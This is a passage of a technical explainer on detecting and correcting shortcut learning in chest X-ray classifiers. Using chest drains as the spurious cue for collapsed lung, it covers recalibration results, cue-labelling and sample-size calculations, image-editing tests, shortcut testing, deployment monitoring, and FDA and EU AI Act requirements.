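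The formula divides the odds by 3 for patients with a drain and multiplies them by 3 for patients without one. This can reverse the ranking of two patients. Before the correction, a patient with a drain and a probability of 0.6 ranks above a patient without one at 0.4. Afterwards, the first has a probability of 0.33 and the second 0.67.

### Tests on chest drains

Kina and Petersen tested this idea on the chest-drain shortcut that earlier studies had found in X-ray classifiers. They used CheXpert, a large public collection, to build training and validation sets in which about 75% of patients with a collapsed lung had a drain and about 75% of the others did not. They fully fine-tuned a DenseNet-121 pretrained on ImageNet and trained small classifiers on two frozen medical backbones, MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight. For another DenseNet-121, they used images from a different collection, SIIM-ACR.

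After ordinary training, they used validation images to fit one correction curve for patients with drains and another for patients without. They weighted the images so that patients with and without a collapsed lung counted equally in each group. The table gives AUC before and after recalibration, on images where the drain agrees with the diagnosis and on conflict images.

| Model | Drain agrees, before | Drain agrees, after | Conflict, before | Conflict, after |
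|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, CheXpert | 0.995 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP, frozen | 0.893 | 0.757 | 0.568 | 0.874 |
| MedImageInsight, frozen | 0.898 | 0.730 | 0.642 | 0.893 |
| DenseNet-121, SIIM-ACR | 0.991 | 0.893 | 0.496 | 0.731 |

An AUC of 0.23 is far worse than guessing and means that the first DenseNet usually gave healthy patients with a drain a higher probability than patients with a collapsed lung and no drain. Recalibration raised the AUC to 0.73 without changing the network's weights. The scores must therefore have contained information beyond the drain, which fits the last-layer finding that a model can encode a core cue but use it too little. Some of that information could still come from another spurious cue.

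The frozen backbones also relied on the drain, though less than the DenseNet did. On a balanced test set, the classifier built on MedImageInsight was overconfident about a collapsed lung when there was a drain and underconfident when there was none, as in the worked example.

AUC fell in every case on images where the drain agreed with the diagnosis, because the model could no longer use the drain to classify them correctly. With the frozen backbones, AUC on these images fell below AUC on conflict images, so the correction may have gone too far.

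Recalibration also can't improve how a model ranks patients within one group. Each correction curve adjusts a whole group's probabilities but normally keeps them in the same order. If a model is bad at distinguishing collapsed from healthy lungs among patients without drains, it is just as bad after recalibration. The gains in the table come entirely from comparisons between patients with a drain and patients without one. For a doctor looking for untreated patients, the correction helps set a sensible alarm threshold but doesn't make a collapsed lung easier to detect.

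Kina and Petersen also compared their recalibration method with Deep Feature Reweighting, which retrains the last layer on balanced images. On the CheXpert DenseNet, Deep Feature Reweighting reached an AUC of only 0.45 on conflict images. They suggest that retraining the last layer is unnecessary. But the comparison may disadvantage Deep Feature Reweighting, because it has to fit a whole layer to a small balanced set, while recalibration fits only a few numbers per group.

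Each test set had only 100 images, or 25 for each combination of drain and diagnosis, so an AUC of 0.73 on conflict images has a margin of error of roughly 0.14. The rise from 0.23 is much too large to be chance, but chance could explain the differences between the recalibrated models. Many of the CheXpert drain labels also came from another classifier, which had an AUC of 0.84 on 60 test images. Kina and Petersen kept only its most confident predictions, but some labels are probably still wrong.

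Recalibration requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain, because that determines which curve to use. Kina and Petersen offer an alternative that needs this information only during training. It adds a penalty when the average predicted probability differs between patients with and without drains who have the same diagnosis. With MedImageInsight, this gave an AUC of 0.773 on images where the drain agreed with the diagnosis and 0.890 on images where the two conflicted, slightly better overall than recalibration. With MedSigLIP, it did slightly worse than recalibration. Both methods require someone to identify the cue and label it in the training or validation images first.

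## Checking cues and calibration before and after deployment

A developer can combine these tests into one evaluation. Take a team that wants to find collapsed lungs on chest X-rays by training a small classifier on a frozen medical backbone such as MedSigLIP. In the experiments of Kina and Petersen, classifiers built this way relied partly on chest drains. The team could work in this order:

1. State the intended cue and the changes expected in use.
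2. List suspect cues, from the data's history and from a search for unknown ones.
3. Label those cues on a test set.
4. Report accuracy and calibration for each group.
5. Alter the suspect cues and count the changed predictions.
6. Test the model at a new site.
7. Decide whether to use the model, against limits set in advance.
8. Monitor it in use.

### The intended cue and the suspects

The intended cue is the visible edge of the collapsed lung, with air and no lung markings beyond it. The team wants to flag patients in an emergency department so that a radiologist reads their X-rays sooner. Few of these patients have a drain yet, so a drain should not affect the prediction.

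To list suspect cues, the team can ask how each image got its label and what else differed between patients. For example, doctors treat a collapsed lung with a drain, staff often X-ray the sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, and hospitals use different side markers and file compression. The team can then tabulate each recorded property against the diagnosis. It should also check which images the backbone was pretrained on, since pretraining may introduce other cues. Kina and Petersen report that, according to the documentation, neither of their two frozen backbones was trained on the X-ray collections they used for testing.

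Software can help check the backbone's features. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) combines more than 20 tests in one open-source package and evaluates 13 that need only the features and some labels. Most of these 13 look for traces of an attribute, such as the patient's sex, that the diagnosis doesn't explain. On simulated features with no such trace, three of the tests gave a false alarm every time. On chest X-rays from CheXpert, between 6 and 8 of the 13 tests flagged sex in each of seven backbones, including DINOv2 and MedSigLIP. Without the three unreliable tests, 3 to 5 of the remaining 10 flagged it. An alarm means that the backbone probably encodes the attribute. This is a reason to add the attribute to the list, but it doesn't show that the classifier relies on it.

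These tests need a named attribute. To look for cues nobody has named, the team can use slice discovery, which groups images with similar features and picks out groups with many errors. But as Achara and colleagues point out, such a group doesn't show which cue caused the errors, so a radiologist has to look at the images. The team can also use a counterfactual explainer, which Delzer and Bender describe as making the smallest change to an image that would reverse the model's answer. If a drain keeps appearing or disappearing in the altered X-rays, the model may be using it as a cue. Attribution maps can suggest more cues to check, although people often miss a shortcut in them when they don't know what to look for.

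### Labelling the cue

Errors in the cue labels can hide a shortcut. Suppose 1,000 test images include 50 conflict images, and an automatic tool gets 10% of the drain labels wrong. The tool correctly marks 45 of the conflict images but also marks 95 of the other 950, for a total of 140. If the model is right on 20% of real conflict images and 95% of the rest, its measured accuracy on those 140 is 71%.

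A person who checked those 140 images would remove the 95 false ones, and accuracy on the remaining 45 would be close to the true 20%. Checking 140 images takes far less work than labelling all 1,000 by hand.

Because Kina and Petersen kept only the most confident automatic labels, their CheXpert results apply to X-rays where the drain was fairly clear to a classifier. A model may rely less on a drain that is faint or partly hidden.

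### How many conflict images a test needs

Even with correct labels, 50 conflict images give only a rough estimate. For a measured accuracy p on n images, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.6 and n = 50, this is 0.136, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. Solving for n gives the number of images needed for a chosen margin:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/margin².

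The table gives the results for a measured accuracy of 60%. The last column assumes that the team draws images at random and 5% of them are conflict images.

| Margin of error | Conflict images needed | Test images needed in all |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points | 50 | 1,000 |
| 10 points | 93 | 1,860 |
| 5 points | 369 | 7,380 |
| 3 points | 1,025 | 20,500 |

In the drain problem, a conflict image shows either a collapsed lung without a drain or a drain without a collapsed lung. If the 50 images split evenly, there are 25 of each kind, which gives a margin of error of 19 points for each. To reduce both margins to 5 points, the team needs 369 images of each kind.

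A team can find cases where the cue and the label disagree faster by searching hospital records than by sampling at random. For example, some patients have a drain but no collapsed lung, because doctors also use drains to remove fluid from around the lungs. Adding extra patients from such a group doesn't bias the accuracy measured within it, provided they are typical of the group. To report an overall accuracy, the team then has to weight each group's accuracy by the group's expected share of patients in deployment.

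The formula doesn't work when a model makes no mistakes, because the margin becomes zero. In that case, a common rule of thumb sets the upper limit of the error rate at about 3/n. A model that gets all 50 conflict images right could still have a true error rate of about 6%.

### Accuracy and calibration for each group

The team should report separate results for patients with and without a drain, and for each diagnosis within those groups. The most important figure for the emergency department is sensitivity among patients without a drain, which is the share of their collapsed lungs that the model flags. An AUC calculated only from these patients is also useful, because a drain cannot help the model rank them.

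A reliability diagram with ten bins would put about five of 50 images in each bin, too few to estimate the bin's disease rate reliably. A simpler check compares a group's average predicted probability with its disease rate. Kina and Petersen note that every standard definition of calibration implies that these two numbers are equal. A difference between them can therefore reveal poor calibration, but they can also be equal in a badly calibrated group.

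The team must also decide which disease rate each group's probabilities should match. One might want the model to be calibrated in both groups and also to give equally sick patients the same average probability whether or not they have a drain. Kina and Petersen cite proofs that no imperfect model can do both when the disease rates differ. To see why, let s₁ be the average probability for patients with a collapsed lung and s₀ the average for those without one, and suppose both are the same with and without a drain. If 75% of patients with a drain and 25% of the others have a collapsed lung, calibration requires

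0.75·s₁ + 0.25·s₀ = 0.75

0.25·s₁ + 0.75·s₀ = 0.25.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives s₁ − s₀ = 1, so s₁ must be 1 and s₀ must be 0, which means only a perfect model meets both conditions.

For the emergency department, the team should give up calibrating the model to each group's disease rate in the archive. Those rates reflect which patients doctors had already treated, and even a model that uses only a shortcut can be perfectly calibrated to them. The team should instead test the model on a set where both groups have the same disease rate, then adjust its probabilities to the rate in the department.

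### Altering the drain

Poor accuracy in a conflict group could also mean that untreated lung collapses are smaller and harder to see. To tell these explanations apart, the team can erase the drain from some X-rays and add one to others. It also needs a control for damage caused by the editing, such as erasing a strip of the same size from a nearby part of the chest. If erasing the drain changes 15% of predictions and the control edit changes 4%, the drain accounts for roughly 11 percentage points of the change.

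Because each patient appears in both versions, this test needs fewer images than a comparison of different patients. If a share h of predictions goes from right to wrong and a share r from wrong to right, the margin for the fall in accuracy is

1.96 × √((h + r − (h − r)²)/n).

Suppose the team edits 400 X-rays and finds h = 8% and r = 2%. Accuracy falls by 6 points, with a margin of error of about 3 points. Comparing two separate sets of 400 patients, with accuracies of 80% and 74%, would give the same fall with a margin of about 6 points.

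The team should keep both predictions for every image, not just the two totals. Wei and colleagues point out that an answer can stay correct while its confidence drops below a system's threshold for accepting it. If erasing a drain from an X-ray lowers the predicted probability of a collapsed lung from 0.9 to 0.6, the label stays the same, but the X-ray could move well down the radiologist's list.

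### Shortcut testing for attributes that nobody can edit

In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) developed a test for attributes that can't be erased from an image, such as a patient's age in an X-ray. They vary how strongly a model encodes age and measure whether the model's performance and fairness also change.

Age can be legitimate evidence, since many diseases are more common in older people. Brown and colleagues therefore count the use of age as a shortcut only if it affects fairness without considerably improving performance. The test has four steps:

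1. Add a second output layer that predicts age, and train it together with the layer that predicts the disease. Both use the same feature extractor.
2. Multiply the age layer's training signal by a chosen factor before it reaches the feature extractor. A positive factor makes the features encode age more strongly, a negative factor makes them encode it less, and zero gives ordinary training.
3. Freeze each finished model and train a linear predictor of age on its features. A smaller average error in years means stronger encoding.
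4. Measure each model's performance and fairness, and check whether fairness is correlated with age encoding across the models.

Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained network on NIH chest X-rays to detect effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. They trained 125 models, one for each combination of 25 factors and five random seeds. Ordinary effusion models encoded some information about age. A linear predictor of age using their features was off by 11.9 years on average, compared with 13.6 years for always guessing the average age and 6.4 years for a network trained only to predict age.

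They measured unfairness by fitting curves to the true and false positive rates across ages. They then repeated the test on two altered datasets, one with a larger age difference between patients with and without effusion and one with almost no difference.

| Training data | Age difference | Mean AUC | Correlation between age error and unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.882 | −0.22 |
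| Biased | 11.2 years | 0.901 | −0.67 |
| Balanced | close to 0 | 0.883 | 0.12 (not significant) |

A negative correlation means that models with less information about age were fairer. The test gave the strongest result where the researchers had strengthened the link between age and disease, and no significant result where they had removed it. Models trained on the biased data also had the highest AUC, so a developer who looked only at AUC would have preferred them.

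Age encoding alone was a poor guide to fairness. Among models with an age-prediction error between 8.5 and 9.5 years, performance differed by about 1.6% per decade of age when the training data were balanced and by about 47% when they were biased.

Brown and colleagues also applied the test to race in a classifier for enlarged hearts. Models that encoded race more strongly tended to be less fair, with a correlation of 0.47. Some fairer models had an AUC as high as the original model's.

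Their last example is a skin classifier that missed more acne in older patients. Patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than the others, and the model encoded age strongly. The correlation was −0.18 and not significant, so they conclude that a shortcut does not appear to be the main cause. But −0.18 is close to the −0.22 that they counted as evidence of a shortcut for effusion. Significance also depends on how many models they train, so the acne result is better treated as unresolved. They acknowledge that the test detects a shortcut but doesn't measure its strength.

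The test needs attribute labels and about a hundred trained models. It also changes the feature extractor, which a team with a frozen backbone can't do. The team could add a small trainable layer between the backbone and the classifier and vary the encoding there. This would take little compute, but Brown and colleagues did not test it.

### Testing at a new site

The team should next run the unchanged model at a hospital that supplied no training images. It should report results for the same groups there, because that hospital will use drains too. If the hospital uses a different scanner, the team can check whether the model makes more errors on that scanner's images, both for patients with drains and for those without.

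When new images are expensive to collect, the team may want to choose the cases most likely to fail. Wei and colleagues tested a way to do this with 44 classifiers of ordinary photographs. They applied synthetic corruptions to each photograph and averaged the probability that the model gave the right class. They then tested the models on new pictures of the same photographs, taken from screens and prints. The 20% of images with the lowest averages contained 67% of the failures on mild screen pictures and 45% on mild print pictures. Choosing by confidence on the original photographs found 58% and 36%.

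Wei and colleagues studied image quality, not spurious cues, so their ranking may work less well for finding shortcuts. Images chosen because the model is likely to fail on them can't be used to estimate how often it fails. To estimate that, the team needs a random or consecutive sample of patients.

### What each check can miss

| Check | What it can miss | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of the backbone's features | Whether the classifier uses what the backbone encodes | Altered images |
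| Attribution maps | Spread-out cues, and cues that viewers don't recognise | A new site |
| Accuracy and calibration by group | Unlabelled cues, and the reason for a poor result | Slice discovery and altered images |
| Altered images | Cues that nobody suspects, and damage from the edit | A new site and control edits |
| Shortcut testing | Unlabelled attributes, and the size of the effect | Accuracy by group |
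| A new site | Cues that also predict the label there | Accuracy by group at that site |

For a cue on the list, the best approach is to measure accuracy by group and also test the model on altered images. The group results show how much the problem harms patients, and the edits show whether the cue causes it. For unlisted cues, the most useful check is testing at the new site, especially if its scanner, staff and patients differ from those at the training hospital.

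Some unreliable cues would pass every check before deployment. For example, a cue might work at both the training hospital and the test site but fail at a third hospital. Testing at more sites reduces this risk, and monitoring after deployment may catch the remaining failures.

### Deciding, and choosing a remedy

The team should set its limits before it sees the results. Suppose it requires a sensitivity of at least 80% among patients without a drain and measures 85%. With 200 collapsed lungs in that group, the 95% interval starts at about 80%, so the model just passes. With 50, the interval starts at about 75%, and the team needs more images before it can decide.

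If the model fails, the team has several options:

| Option | What it requires | Costs and limits |
|---|---|---|
| New training data | Many conflict images | Slow and expensive, and a new source can bring new cues |
| Retraining the last layer | A balanced set with cue labels, and good features | Takes minutes, but can overfit a small set |
| Another backbone | New features for every image, and a repeat of all the checks | The new backbone may encode the same cue |
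| Recalibration by group | The cue label for every new patient | Very cheap, but doesn't improve ranking within a group |
| Narrower use | A reliable way to exclude unsuitable cases | Fewer patients benefit |

To help decide whether to keep the backbone, the team can train a new last layer on balanced images and measure the AUC among patients who were not in the training set and have no drain. If the AUC is high, the backbone encodes the signs of disease and the team can keep it. If the AUC stays low with a reasonably large balanced set, the team probably needs another backbone or full fine-tuning.

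Kina and Petersen's results for the frozen MedImageInsight backbone allow a direct comparison of the less demanding remedies. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two AUCs, 2ab/(a + b). Kina and Petersen used it to choose settings because it penalises gains on one kind of image that come with losses on the other.

| Remedy | AUC, drain agrees | AUC, conflict | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
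| None | 0.898 | 0.642 | 0.749 |
| Retrained last layer | 0.747 | 0.689 | 0.713 |
| Recalibration by group | 0.730 | 0.893 | 0.803 |
| Penalty during training | 0.773 | 0.890 | 0.828 |
| Penalty, then recalibration | 0.683 | 0.943 | 0.792 |

Adding recalibration to the penalty made the harmonic mean worse, so a team shouldn't assume that combining remedies helps. Retraining the last layer did no better than leaving the model unchanged. Its results varied widely between runs, and with only 100 test images, the small differences in the table are weak evidence. Delzer and Bender also note that independent benchmarks have sometimes found that ordinary training matches or beats specialised remedies, so teams should keep the original model in the comparison.

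Recalibration is easier in the emergency department than on a ward. If no emergency patient has a drain yet, the team can apply the same correction to everyone without labelling drains. This correction would not change the order of patients on the radiologist's list.

Restricting a model's use solves some problems but not others. If the model fails only with one type of scanner, the team can exclude that scanner. Restricting the model to patients with drains would avoid its worst errors, but those patients are already being treated.

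The team should test the chosen remedy on images it did not use to make the choice. Suppose five remedies all have a true accuracy of 60% on conflict images, and the team measures each on 50 such images. If their errors are independent, the highest of the five scores will average about 68% by chance.

### Monitoring in use

A model can pass every check and fail later, for example when the hospital buys a new scanner or changes how it processes images. The team can look for warning signs before anyone confirms a diagnosis by tracking the share of images from each scanner, the share of patients with a drain, and the average predicted probability in each group. A change in any of these is a reason to investigate, though it may only mean that the mix of patients has changed.

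Measuring sensitivity requires confirmed diagnoses, which accumulate slowly. Suppose a department takes 2,000 chest X-rays a month, and 40 of them (2%) show a collapsed lung without a drain. To estimate a sensitivity of about 80% to within 5 percentage points, the team needs 246 such cases, which would take about six months to collect. Pooling results from several hospitals would be faster but could hide a failure at one of them.

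The team also needs to confirm diagnoses in patients the model did not flag. If doctors follow up only the flagged X-rays, the model could miss half of all collapsed lungs without anyone noticing. A radiologist can read a random sample of the unflagged X-rays without seeing the model's answer.

After any change to the scanner, the processing software or the model, the team can rerun the edited images from the original evaluation. This takes little time and doesn't depend on new diagnoses. If the model has become more sensitive to drains, the rerun can show this long before there are enough missed cases to reveal the change.

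### What rules and reporting standards require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic software of this kind as a medical device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology. Most reached the market after the manufacturer showed that the device was substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

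The most relevant guidance, the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, is still a draft. Published in January 2025, it contains nonbinding recommendations and is marked "Not for Implementation". MedTech Dive reports that it recommends evaluating performance across subgroups, describing how the data were collected, explaining how the results generalise across clinical sites, and planning for monitoring after sale. MedDeviceGuide, an unofficial guide, adds that manufacturers should identify possible confounders, such as a scanner that produced all the images of diseased patients. Listing such suspect cues is only part of testing whether a model relies on them.

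For fiscal 2026, the FDA put the final version of the guidance on its lower-priority list. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that on October 1, 2026, the agency made it a top priority for the following 12 months. Even the final version cannot require a cue check, because FDA guidance of this kind is nonbinding.

The FDA's final guidance on updates, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans in which a manufacturer describes future changes to a device and how it will assess them. According to the Congressional Research Service, the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission. A team that expects to retrain its last layer could include the drain test in its plan. If the plan relied on in-distribution accuracy alone, the team could release an update that made the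 model rely more on drains.

Monitoring rules may also change. Congress has required the FDA to report whether it needs new legal powers to oversee how AI devices perform after deployment, and in September 2025 the agency asked the public how best to measure that performance.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout their life, and requires providers to state the accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for biases that could affect health and safety. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists by purpose, and to August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. As adopted in 2024, the Act includes medical devices that need an outside assessment among these products. A shortcut could breach either article, but neither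 requires a test that alters a suspected cue.

Reporting checklists apply to published studies, not to products. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for clinical prediction models, includes items on calibration and performance in key subgroups. STARD-AI, a 2025 checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy, includes items on where the data came from and how researchers considered bias. Both help readers spot a suspicious dataset, but researchers can complete either without testing whether a drain changes the model's answer.
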